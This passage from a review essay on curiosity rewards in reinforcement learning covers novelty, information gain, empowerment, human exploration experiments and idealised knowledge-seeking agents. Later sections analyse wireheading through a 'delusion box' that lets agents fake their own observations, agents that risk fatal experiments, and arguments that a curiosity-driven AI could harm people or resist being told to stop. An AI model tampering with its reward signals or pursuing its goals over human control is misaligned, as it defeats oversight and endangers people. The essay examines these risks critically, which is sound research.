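where $C_{s,a}$ counts how often the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $C_{s,a,s'}$ how often that led to $s'$. Before any experience, every action appears to lead anywhere with equal probability. If the panel's four buttons belong to a world with 100 states, the agent's estimate of its control grows as follows:

| Tries of each button | True empowerment | Naive empowerment |
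|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 1 | 2 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 10 | 2 bits | 1.79 bits |

An agent's estimate of its control rises with its knowledge, as Yiu and colleagues would expect. But unfamiliar places look uncontrollable to the agent, and in simulations by Gruaz and colleagues, agents that sought naive empowerment stayed in places they had already explored.

### Ice and lava

Mantiuk and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward in small grid worlds. Their main world contains walls, ice and lava. On ice the agent slips in random directions, and lava ends the episode. The agent starts in a corner room and has to pass a bottleneck of walls and lava to get out. It can reach the larger area beyond by a shortcut across the ice or by a longer, reliable route. The agent can only move forward, turn left or turn right.

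The tabular agent's states were defined by hand as its position and direction, and it counted the transitions it had seen. Its novelty reward was high for rarely visited states. Its information-gain reward was how far it expected one more observation to move its forecast. Its empowerment reward was calculated one step ahead with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Two more rewards were the sum and the product of information gain and empowerment. Each agent ran five times, for 10,000 steps each time.

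The information-gain agent discovered the most states, but it often died. It kept returning to the ice to learn how it would slip, and sometimes it slid into the lava. Its reward for the ice fades, to roughly $1/(2n^2)$ nats after $n$ tries for a slip with two equally likely results, but any of those tries can end in the lava.

The empowerment agent never died or left its starting state. The one-step horizon explains much of this. With three actions, one-step empowerment can't exceed $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits. The agent reaches this maximum in almost any safe cell, because turning left, turning right and pressing forward lead to three different states. This holds even in front of a wall, where pressing forward leaves the agent's state unchanged. So once the agent had learned the effects of its actions at the start, it had nothing to gain by going anywhere else. Although one-step empowerment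 can distinguish floor from ice, it has the same value in a closed corner as at the entrance to a large hall.

An agent rewarded with the sum of the two rewards explored most of the world and avoided the ice once it had learned that it couldn't control its movements there. It discovered more states per death than an agent with either reward alone.

### The same rewards on learned latent states

In the same world, the researchers also tested a DreamerV3 agent that learned its latent states from images. With the empowerment reward, it explored the whole corner room but again failed to pass the bottleneck. Combining the rewards helped, but less than it had helped the tabular agent.

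They then built four simpler kinds of world, each either harmful or harmless and either deterministic or random. In the random ones, chance decided where walls stood or where moving balls blocked the way. The agents first explored without a task, then had to reach goals for an ordinary task reward in new worlds of the same kind. Novelty and information gain prepared them better for the deterministic worlds, and empowerment for the random ones. The combined rewards generally did at least as well as the best single reward.

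The agents' movements during exploration help explain these results. In deterministic worlds, the empowerment agent settled in open areas far from walls and lava. In random worlds it kept moving, apparently because it could no longer stay in control by standing still. The information-gain agent, by contrast, stayed near its starting point in the harmless random worlds and watched the walls move. It saw many different images but rarely reached a goal.

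The novelty agent saw the least variety of all. Mantiuk and colleagues explain that a few dimensions of its latent states kept changing as the world model learned, so familiar places kept counting as new. This false novelty, which a drifting encoder can produce, let the agent collect its reward without going anywhere.

### What the grid worlds can show

The researchers conclude that in practice, contrary to theory, information gain often fails to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Their Dreamer experiments can't support this, because the reward they call information gain is the divergence between the latent posterior and the latent prior, which stays high for noise even after the model has learned everything it can. The agent that watched the moving walls was therefore doing what it was rewarded for. Ensemble disagreement or another estimate of true information gain might have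 done better in the random worlds.

The result for empowerment has a similar limit. Finding the best mixture of actions on the learned latent states required too much computation, so the researchers calculated one-step mutual information under a random policy. A longer horizon might have captured the additional options beyond the bottleneck. The agent's failure to get through it is evidence against one-step empowerment, but not necessarily against empowerment over many steps.

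The switch from hand-made to learned states also changed the formulas for information gain and empowerment, so if the combined reward worked less well on learned latents, either the latents or the new formulas could be responsible. The worlds were small grids, which the researchers note leave out the difficulties of open-ended worlds. The study does show that rewards for knowledge and control can fail in different places, and that simply adding the two rewards together can make up for some of these failures.

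### People and a switchable source of noise

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the common view that people aren't distracted by the noisy TV. Their environment had 61 states, each shown as an image on a screen, and participants moved between images by choosing one of three disks. A path of six states led to a goal. Wrong choices on the path led to two trap states, and a side exit led to 50 states connected at random. In each of those 50 states, one disk always led back to the path and the other two brought up another random image, so this part of the environment worked like a TV with a remote control.

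The analysis covered 57 people, who each had to find a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but in practice each person could reach only one, and its value differed from person to person. People had good reason to keep searching after finding the 2-franc goal but none after finding the 4-franc goal.

The 2-franc group searched longest and spent the most time among the random images. Its searches didn't get shorter over the last four rounds, although in theory the participants could have worked out that the random part led nowhere. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random part. Not knowing the layout doesn't explain this well, since 30 of the 57 participants could afterwards draw the complete path from the traps to the last state before the goal.

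The researchers fitted four models to the choices. The models differed only in their intrinsic reward, which was novelty, information gain or surprise in three of them and absent in the fourth. The novelty model fitted most participants best, and the information gain model came second. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of individual choices in the first round and more than 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing.

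The random part has 50 images, and a visitor needs about 220 random jumps on average to see them all. Each image therefore stays rare for a long time, and a novelty reward fades slowly. The experiment shows a lasting attraction to varied random images, but not that people would watch a few random images forever. The models are also complicated, with about 30 parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues regard them more as summaries of the data than as theories of how people think.

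### Learning progress in people

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, gave 382 people a choice of four guessing games. Each game had its own family of monsters, and the player guessed which of two foods a monster liked. In three games the monsters' features determined the answer, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the answer was random. After 15 compulsory rounds of each game, everyone played 250 rounds of whichever games they liked. One group had instructions to learn as much as possible for a test, and the other could choose freely. They divided their time like this:

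| Game | Preparing for a test | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| One feature varies and decides | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Two features vary, one decides | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features vary, both decide | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random answers | 36.9% | 23.4% |

People preparing for the test spent the most time on the game that nobody could learn. This may have been a reasonable mistake, because a player who is right half the time can't easily tell a random game from one with a rule they haven't found yet. Still, the totals alone don't show that people avoided noise.

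The evidence for learning progress comes from models of individual choices. The best-fitting models included both a player's current success rate and the recent change in it. People who chose games of intermediate difficulty also learned the most.

Young children may also use learning progress to decide what to explore. In *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues had 102 children guess where characters were hiding on a touchscreen. The characters followed predictable but noisy patterns, and the children could switch to a different character at any time. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) propose that people can infer from their knowledge of a task that they are getting closer to a goal, even while their measured performance stays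 the same. This inferred progress may influence which goals they choose.

### Empowerment in an alchemy game

The largest human study favours empowerment as an explanation of exploration. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4.7 million moves by 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. The game offers no points or prizes. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to create up to 720 others. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything.

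The study defines an element's empowerment as the number of new elements it can lead to. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to one. This count is simpler than channel capacity, but the two rise together here because a given combination always produces the same result.

The researchers predicted which combinations players tried by comparing each choice with a random alternative the player had passed over. In the best model, the weights were 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty, measured by how rarely the player had used an element. Players were also more likely to keep playing after creating elements with many uses.

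Some of this could reflect a desire for success, since a combination that produces nothing can't be empowering. The researchers therefore compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failed choices only with failed ones. Empowerment still had a positive weight in a version of the model based on the game's true rules, but it was only 0.08.

They also tested two smaller versions of the game with the same rules. In the first, 97 people saw ordinary names and pictures. In the second, 98 people saw scrambled pictures and invented names such as "Vode" and "Nank". Empowerment had a weight of 0.30 in the first version and −0.05 in the second, while uncertainty had a weight of 0.09 in both. People who couldn't guess what an element might be good for didn't seek empowering elements, just as an agent can't seek control that its world model doesn't represent.

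In a similar game, people who sought control also learned more. Dai and Gopnik (2025), in *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, had 40 adults combine coloured objects to discover a hidden rule and then tested what they had learned. Empowerment, information gain and the variety of states visited all predicted which combinations people tried, but only empowerment predicted their test results. That experiment based information gain on how often someone had tried an action, so the measure was closer to novelty. A second experiment used a detector that responded to certain features with some randomness, and measured information gain as an actual reduction in uncertainty. In this experiment, information gain and empowerment both predicted who identified the right features.

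*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compared children, adults and artificial agents in *Crafter*, a game like Minecraft. The children's and adults' progress correlated with entropy and empowerment. In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept growing. But skilled players end up with more options even if they aren't seeking them, so this correlation is weaker evidence about motives than the choices in the alchemy game.

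### Children, adults and star machines

Yiu and colleagues designed experiments to separate control from variety. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that changed the size of a star. On one machine, all three slots produced the same size. On another, the big, medium and small slots produced stars of matching size. On the third, every slot produced random sizes. The choice of slot thus gives $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits of empowerment on the machine with matching sizes and 0 bits on the other two.

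Each machine then received a new, extra-small slot, and participants had to make an extra-small star. 46% of children and 81% of adults correctly chose the new slot on the machine with matching sizes. When asked which machine they would keep for making new things, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose that machine.

These answers show that people recognise control when they need it for a task, but not that they value it for its own sake. The question about which machine they would keep to play with comes closer to testing that. The share choosing the machine with matching sizes fell to 31% of children and 59% of adults, and the share choosing the random machine rose in both groups. The children's choices were spread about evenly over the three machines, although only one offered any control over the size of the star.

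In a second study, one machine let the user control size and the other let the user control brightness. Each varied another feature at random. When the goal was to make things bigger, 73% of 66 children and 80% of 60 adults chose the machine that controlled size, so most could ignore irrelevant randomness when they had a specific goal.

Older experiments with infants, which Yiu and colleagues review, give better evidence that control is rewarding in itself. In the 1970s, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to babies' feet, and three-month-olds learned to kick to make the mobile move. In related experiments, babies kept producing an effect even when they only glanced at it to check that their action had worked. They smiled and cooed when they caused the effect, but not when it happened regardless of what they did.

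### Why the studies disagree

Gruaz and colleagues suggest an explanation for these different results. If curiosity evolved to serve some purpose, such as discovering places or building an accurate model, the best reward for that purpose would depend on the environment. People might therefore use novelty in one experiment and empowerment in another.

To test the first half of this idea, the researchers simulated agents with six intrinsic rewards in randomly generated worlds. Most worlds had 100 states, arranged in corridors and rooms. Some rooms were easy to enter from elsewhere, some had exits to many distant places, and in some every action had a random result. The researchers measured how quickly an agent found all the states, how evenly it visited them, and how accurate its model became.

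The rewards ranked differently in different worlds. When the states lay in a straight line, novelty was among the best rewards for discovering states. When each state branched into several paths, it was among the worst, because the agent preferred visiting places it knew to be rare to trying unknown actions. In worlds with a random room, agents rewarded for surprise tended to stay in that room, while agents rewarded for information gain were less affected. Information gain here was the actual change in the agent's model, so this result supports the view that the Dreamer agent's attraction to moving walls came from its formula for information gain.

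An equal mix of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three measures across another 135 classes of world. Naive empowerment did badly everywhere. However, these worlds had no lava, and all three measures reward exploration and knowledge but not staying safe or keeping options open.

The explanation fits the human experiments, but it is too flexible to be convincing without predictions made in advance. Gruaz and colleagues suggest one such prediction. In an earlier experiment, novelty guided people in an environment much like a straight line. If people adapt to their environment, another reward should describe their behavior better in a branching version. If novelty still fits best, people may rely on it everywhere.

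The studies also compared different sets of rewards, so they would probably have disagreed even if everyone explored in the same way:

| Study | Rewards in the comparison | Unlearnable noise | Best description of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modirshanechi and colleagues | Novelty, information gain, surprise | Yes | Novelty |
| Ten and colleagues | Success rate, learning progress | Yes | Both together |
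| Brändle and colleagues | Empowerment, rarity of use, recency | No | Mainly empowerment, if names are meaningful |
| Dai and Gopnik, second experiment | Entropy, information gain, empowerment | Yes | Empowerment and information gain |

None of them included both learning progress and empowerment. The scrambled alchemy game shows that the reward that best describes a person depends on what that person already knows, as well as on the environment. The rules were the same in both versions, and only the players' ability to guess the results differed.

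### The missing comparison

The published experiments with agents leave a similar gap. Hou and colleagues compared seven exploration methods, with and without noise, in their test with the car in a valley, but did not include empowerment. Mantiuk and colleagues included empowerment and a learned world model, but their reward for information gain responds to noise. Gruaz and colleagues calculated information gain properly, but on states defined by hand.

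A direct comparison would give every agent the same world model and change only the reward. The rewards would include prediction error, the divergence between posterior and prior, ensemble disagreement, learning progress, one-step and multi-step empowerment, and combinations of knowledge and control. The world would contain a TV, and the researchers could raise its number of pictures from 1 to 256. The picture would first change by itself, and then only when the agent pressed a button. The researchers would measure how accurately the model predicted everything learnable, how many places the agent reached, how often it died and how well it performed on later tasks.

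Each agent would also run twice, once with an encoder pretrained on shared data and frozen, and once with an encoder that learns from the agent's own exploration. The frozen run would isolate the effect of the reward, and the difference between the runs would show how much the agent's behavior depends on the reward and the representation changing together.

Such a test could overturn the main pattern in the Dreamer experiments. If an agent rewarded for ensemble disagreement explores the random worlds well, where one rewarded for posterior–prior divergence fails, the problem is that divergence measure and not seeking knowledge. If an agent rewarded for many-step empowerment goes through the bottleneck, the agent that stayed in its corner room was looking too few steps ahead, and seeking control does not by itself keep an agent from exploring.

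## When the goal is defined by the agent's own uncertainty

An agent that keeps watching a noisy TV may have the wrong goal, or a good goal and a poor estimate of its own uncertainty. It is hard to separate these explanations in experiments with learned world models, because such a model only approximates what the agent ought to believe. Theorists avoid this problem by studying knowledge-seeking agents, idealised Bayesian agents whose only goal is to learn which environment they are in. Their beliefs are exact, so if they are still drawn to noise, a poor estimate can't be the reason.

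### Improbable histories and information gain

A knowledge-seeking agent starts with a list of possible environments. Each environment $\nu$ gives a probability $\nu(x)$ to the next observation $x$, given everything the agent has done and seen so far. The agent holds a belief $w_\nu$ in each environment, forecasts with the weighted average $\xi$, and updates by Bayes' rule:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x),\qquad w_\nu\leftarrow w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}.$$

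In the most general version, the list contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones. No real computer could run that agent, but theorists can prove theorems about it.

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, wanted an agent that explores its whole world optimally and needs no teacher. His agents get more reward for more improbable histories. The Shannon agent receives $-\log_2\xi(h)$ for a history $h$, and the Square agent receives $-\xi(h)$. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, replaced this with a reward for information gain, the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs:

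$$r=H(w_{\text{before}})-H(w_{\text{after}}).$$

On average, this reduction in entropy equals the KL divergence of the new beliefs from the old, so the researchers named their agent the KL agent. A single observation can still bring a negative reward. If the agent was 90% sure which of two environments it was in and a surprising observation lowers that to 50%, the entropy of its beliefs rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit.

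The two kinds of reward agree when every environment on the list is deterministic. Each environment then gives the actual observation a probability of either 1 or 0, and $\xi(x)$ is simply the total belief in the environments that predicted it. Bayes' rule removes the others and divides the surviving beliefs by $\xi(x)$. The divergence of the new beliefs from the old is therefore

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w_{\text{after}}\,\|\,w_{\text{before}})=\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)},$$

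which is exactly the surprise. In a deterministic world an improbable observation always rules out a lot of environments. In a random world it may rule out none, because part of the surprise is noise that the true environment would produce anyway.

The devices in the imaginary room show the difference, and they also show that it depends on the list:

| Device and list of environments | Surprise | Information gain |
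|---|---|---|
| Curtain, 256 possible fixed pictures, first look | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| TV, one environment that draws pictures at random | 8 bits | 0 bits |
| TV, one deterministic environment for each possible sequence of pictures | 8 bits | 8 bits |

In the last row, each press rules out 255 of every 256 remaining sequences, so the agent learns 8 bits about which sequence is the true one. Its forecast for the next picture is the same as in the row above, 1/256 for each. The agent keeps collecting information gain at the TV, even though it maximises the right quantity and calculates it exactly. An agent can only recognise noise if its list includes environments with randomness in them.

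Orseau's first agents did not consider random environments. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he explains that the 2011 agent may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned TV forever. The 2013 agent considers all computable random environments, and Orseau and colleagues show that it doesn't treat noise as information.

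The agreement in deterministic worlds has an exception. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes two environments that can end after an action. Action α leads to another observation with probability 0.1, and that observation reveals which environment the agent is in. Action β leads to another observation with probability 0.5, but that observation is the same in both environments. The entropy formula gives α a value of 0.43 and β a value of 0.5, so an agent rewarded for improbable observations chooses β and learns nothing. This happens because the formula leaves out the probability that the world ends.

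Where these conditions hold, both kinds of knowledge-seeking agent are guaranteed to approach the best possible exploration in every deterministic computable environment, according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). The KL agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, whereas an agent that maximises an ordinary reward generally learns only what its own behaviour leads to.

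### Exact agents in a grid world

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared the Shannon, Square and KL agents in simulation. The main environment was a maze on a 10-by-10 grid, where the agent could see only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time, which the knowledge-seeking agents treated as one more thing to observe. The agents updated their beliefs exactly but planned approximately, by sampling 600 possible futures of six steps each before every action.

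With the simpler list of environments, the agent knew the layout of the maze and had only to locate the dispenser. After that, it had nothing left to learn, and only the payouts remained unpredictable. The Shannon and Square agents stayed at the dispenser, while the KL agent wandered at random and explored slightly more. With the richer list, the agent was also uncertain about the walls and about the number and reliability of dispensers. All three agents then explored more, and the KL agent explored by far the most. In one run, it had found the dispenser by step 36, ignored it, and explored over 90% of the maze by step 440.

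*AIXIjs* (2017), the thesis that accompanies the experiments, adds a noisy TV, a tile next to the starting point that shows random observations, each less probable than anything the agent expects to see elsewhere. The Shannon and Square agents watch it constantly and never explore, while the KL agent ignores it.

Rewards based on improbability are therefore flawed as objectives, because better inference doesn't stop them from attracting the agent to noisy places. The same is true of the divergence between latent posterior and latent prior. When true information gain appears to have this problem, the fault lies in the estimate or the hypotheses. Ensemble disagreement, for example, overestimates the value of noisy places while data are scarce. The grid worlds are a favourable test of information gain, however, because the agent's hypotheses always included the true environment.

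### When there is nothing left to learn

Exact inference doesn't solve every problem. If $w_0$ is the agent's initial belief and $w_T$ its belief after $T$ steps, the gains add up to the total fall in entropy:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]=H(w_0)-\mathbb E\big[H(w_T)\big]\ \le\ H(w_0).$$

An agent can't expect to learn more than it was uncertain about at the start. In the simpler grid world, 100 tiles could have held the dispenser, so the KL agent could expect to gain at most $\log_2 100\approx6.6$ bits in its lifetime. The Shannon agent receives about 0.81 bits per step at the dispenser and exceeds that total on its ninth step there.

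The limit applies only if the initial entropy is finite. A belief spread thinly enough over infinitely many environments has infinite entropy, and so does a belief about a quantity that can take any value in a range. The reward then never stops, but it can arrive very slowly. A thousand flips of a fair coin give about 4 bits of information about its bias, and a million flips give only about 9.

A reward that runs out helps an agent that explores before it starts a task. BayesExp, an agent that maximises ordinary rewards, starts a burst of knowledge-seeking whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Since only a finite amount of information is available, it explores less and less often and eventually spends most of its time on the task. But for an agent with no other goal, every action eventually has the same value. The KL agent's random wandering could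 do no damage in a maze.

### Trivia

Information gain also doesn't measure usefulness. Suppose the room had 1,000 curtains, each hiding one of 256 pictures, and one of the pictures showed the code for the door. Every curtain would offer 8 bits, so the agent would have no reason to look for the code first. It would look behind about 500 curtains on average before finding the code, and then carry on with the rest.

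This is less of a problem if the agent has time to learn everything and nobody knows which task will come. But the real world contains far more trivia than any agent could learn, such as the position of every grain of sand on a beach. A designer could count only information about chosen questions, or add a preference for regular or interesting situations, as some of the robot experiments do. Both approaches require someone to decide what is worth knowing, because the agent's uncertainty doesn't show which information matters.

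### Fatal experiments

An agent can do itself permanent harm while learning about its environment. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning rules this out by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption. It studies agents that receive ordinary rewards and are guaranteed, in every computable environment, to approach the best performance possible from their current position.

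They also assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action with nearly maximal rewards forever. They prove that, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible to such an agent. The agent is therefore eventually either destroyed or unable to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose that ability only by losing many other abilities too. As an example of how much would have to be restricted, they point out that mental hospitals see even a pen as a danger.

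However much the agent has seen, some computable environment fits all of it and still contains a heaven that the agent could reach by a course of action it hasn't tried recently. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent must keep trying everything. If each try of a dangerous action is fatal with probability 0.001, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and a 0.0045% chance of surviving 10,000.

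The theorem doesn't cover pure knowledge-seekers, which need not repeat an experiment once its result is certain. Orseau and colleagues show that the KL agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it would learn nothing more. A danger that the agent is unsure about is a different matter. Suppose a lever is fatal with probability $p$, pulling it reveals whether it is, and $R$ bits remain to be learned elsewhere. The expected totals are

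$$\text{lever first: } H(p)+(1-p)R,\qquad \text{lever last: } R+H(p).$$

With $p=0.5$ and $R=10$, these are 6 and 11 bits. A patient agent therefore learns everything else first, then pulls the lever because that last bit is the only reward left. If the agent can pull the lever only now, it does so whenever $H(p)>pR$. For a 1% risk of death, it pulls when fewer than about 8 bits remain elsewhere. The agent values its survival only for what it can still learn, so it takes greater risks as its knowledge becomes more complete. In Mantiuk and colleagues' grid worlds, the information-gain agent that kept returning to the ice near the lava also placed no separate value on its own survival.

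Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects exploration to yield more information. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that it hands over control less and less often. In a simple simulated world with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and agents with a stronger guarantee. The method depends on a mentor who knows which experiments to avoid.

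It may be a mistake to require the guarantee at all. In a forum discussion with nearly the same title as the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one participant remarks that even a weaker form of it seems too strong a requirement. The reply is that weaker requirements tend to lead back to maximising expected reward over the environments that the designers consider plausible. Such an agent can leave the lever alone if the likely loss outweighs the likely gain, but it may then miss a heaven.

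### The delusion box

An agent might also get its reward by tampering with its own senses. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), model this with a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent sends the box a program $d_t$, and the box applies it to the world's output $o^e_t$:

$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t).$$

The agent can leave its observations as they are or replace them with anything it can program.

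Ring and Orseau consider four agents. The reward-maximising agent programs the box to show the highest reward. If it would otherwise earn half the maximum on average, it does this by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. The goal-seeking agent, whose goal is defined by its observations, makes the box display success. The agent that maximises correct predictions makes the box display something trivial to predict, which cuts it off from the world. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns more from the world outside. It already knows what it programmed the box to show, as Orseau told MIRI, so the output teaches it only that the box works.

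Ring and Orseau acknowledge that these arguments are informal. The arguments also depend on the knowledge-seeker preferring improbable histories and on every environment on its list being deterministic. If the box had a source of random numbers, each 8-bit draw would make the history 256 times less probable, so this agent would have the same reason to use the box as to watch the TV. An agent rewarded for information gain, with random environments on its list, would not have that reason.

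A harder test is a box that offers fresh patterns the agent can learn. Suppose the box randomly assigns one of 256 pictures to each of four buttons every morning and keeps the assignment until midnight. The agent can learn all 32 bits of the day's assignment, and the next day there are 32 more.

Whether this counts as knowledge again depends on the agent's list of environments. If the agent already knows that the box draws a new assignment each day and treats the draw as chance, each assignment is just noise that lasts a day, and its information gain is zero. If its list has a separate environment for each possible series of assignments, it gains 32 bits a day. This can't go on forever if the prior has finite entropy, since 320 bits would last at most ten days on average. But with a broad prior, the agent could keep gaining 32 bits a day for a very long time.

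Ring and Orseau's conclusion therefore holds for a box that contains only what the agent puts into it. If the box generates its own novelty, the designer has to decide how long the result of a random choice must last before it counts as a fact. Even if a decorator chose the picture behind the curtain by tossing a coin, most people would still say that an agent learns something by looking at it.

Limited computing power gives a real agent another way to exploit the box. An ideal agent immediately knows every consequence of its own program, but a real agent could tell the box to show digits of a number it hasn't calculated, or game levels from a generator it started itself. The output would be new to its model even though the agent requested it.

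*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) defines the agent's goal over its model of the world instead of over its observations, so that false observations no longer count as success. It also notes that this remedy requires an accurate model, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may come to harm even without a delusion box.

### Relearning what the network forgot

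Unlike a Bayesian agent with exact inference, a neural network can forget evidence, because training on new data changes weights that it also uses for old data. An agent that uses one could therefore keep moving between two rooms and collect rewards for relearning each, without ever knowing more than before.

The form of the reward decides whether this pays. With the entropy difference above, losing 8 bits costs as much as relearning them earns, provided the reward also counts losses. Schmidhuber's confidence module has similar protection. Suppose its estimate of the error in room A is 1 when the agent leaves, and forgetting raises the true error to 3. On the agent's return the estimate first climbs, which gives negative rewards, and then falls back to 1 as the model relearns. Since each reward is the estimate before minus the estimate after, the total over the whole cycle is

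$$C_{\text{start}}-C_{\text{end}}=1-1=0,$$

however high the estimate climbs in between. Clipping negative rewards to zero, as some methods do, removes this protection and leaves only the payment for relearning. Rewards that are never negative, such as prediction error, RND and ensemble disagreement, never had it.

Two experiments described earlier come close to showing that an agent returns to a place because its network has lost what it once learned there, but neither tested this. Li and colleagues made an unchanged world surprising again, but they forced the forgetting by resetting the network. In Mantiuk and colleagues' study, familiar places kept counting as new, but the cause was drift in the latent states. Agents like Dreamer, which keep training on stored experience, should be less prone to this effect, at least while the old experience remains stored.

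### Would a curious AI protect people?

In 2023 Elon Musk, who had just founded the AI company xAI, proposed making its systems as curious and truth-seeking as possible as a way to make very powerful AI safe. He argued that such an AI would favour humanity because humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars". He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to choose whose morality to use.

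The theory of knowledge-seeking agents gives the idea some support. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeker might be the best basis for a general AI, because it was the only one of their four agents that stayed interested in the real world. This is a reason to expect that a knowledge-seeker won't deceive itself, but it doesn't show how the agent would treat the things it studies.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He likes the spirit of the plan but thinks that nobody could reliably build such an AI and that it would be dangerous if they did. He mainly compares it to scientists who study fruit flies, whose curiosity doesn't benefit the flies. An AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness and arrange some of each for comparison. It might learn more efficiently by scanning people and running simulations than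 by leaving society intact. After studying happy people for long enough, it would move on to other subjects.

That last argument follows from the limit on total information gain, at least for an AI that starts with finite uncertainty. A defender of Musk's view could answer that people keep producing new facts by inventing things. But these inventions might count as chance to the AI, like the daily assignments in the box. Even if they count as knowledge, they are one source among many, and the AI has reason to keep people around only while no other use of the same resources would teach it more.

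Other objections in the essay depend on which kind of curiosity the AI has. Alexander imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and destroys the solar system so that there is nothing left to know. An AI that maximises correct predictions might do this, but one that maximises information gain would not, because removing facts is not a way of learning them. He also suggests that an AI might replace people with random noise if its definition of complexity ranks noise above people. The Shannon agent has this flaw, unlike the KL agent. Alexander raises both cases to show that training can't ensure which definition an AI ends up with, so finding a better formula does little to answer him, and the fruit-fly argument applies even to the best formula.

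He adds that people who build an AI that follows orders can tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop. They can't tell it to stop if curiosity is its basic goal.

Later critics addressed both parts of the reply. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, reports that xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. According to the supplement, Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please, that changing its instructions hadn't solved the problem, and that the cause was in the underlying model. He now wanted to train new versions on cleaned data. The supplement argues that training an AI to seek truth doesn't reliably make it care about truth, and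 that an AI that did care about truth above all would be lethal, because healthy and free people are an inefficient way to produce truths.

The Grok episode is evidence that developers struggle to give an AI the character they intend. It is weak evidence about Musk's main claim, because a chatbot instructed to speak bluntly is not an agent that maximises what it learns. A forum post, *maximal curiousity is not useful*, describes a related confusion. People mostly want truth because it helps them reach other goals, not for its own sake. An AI that looks curious in training may have either motive, and if it wants truth to reach other goals, its behaviour towards people will depend on those goals.

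### Experiments that could decide

The question about noise is the easiest to test. Researchers could give an exact Bayesian agent and a neural one the same small world with a TV, the same reward for information gain, and hypotheses that include randomness. If only the neural agent stays at the TV, the fault is in its estimate of information gain. They could then remove the random environments from the exact agent's hypotheses and see whether it stays too. With the delusion box, they could lengthen the time between new assignments from one step to thousands and record when each agent starts to use the box, which would show how long an assignment must last before the agent treats it as a fact rather than noise.

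To test for forgetting, researchers would alternate between two rooms and measure the model's error on stored observations from the room the agent has left. If the agent goes back when that error rises, and stops going back when training on old data prevents the rise, forgetting is the cause of its return. To measure how much trivia slows learning, they would only need to add useless facts to the world and count the steps each agent takes to learn the facts that later tasks require.

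Cohen and colleagues' theorem needs no experimental confirmation, but it doesn't establish how much an agent loses in practice by acting safely. An experiment could test this in a world with several levers whose effects the agent doesn't know, some fatal and some leading to large new areas. It could measure how much the agent fails to discover when it takes fewer risks, and how good a mentor has to be to make up the difference.

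Musk's claim is the hardest to test, because it concerns an AI far more capable than any laboratory agent. A small experiment could still test the reasoning. It would put an agent in a world of simulated creatures with varied behaviour, which the agent could watch, cage or take apart. Researchers would vary how much the agent can learn from each action. If it leaves the creatures alone only when it learns most from watching them, curiosity protects them only by coincidence. For Musk's argument to hold, the agent would have to leave them alone even when it would learn more by taking them apart, and a reward for information gain gives it no reason to do that.
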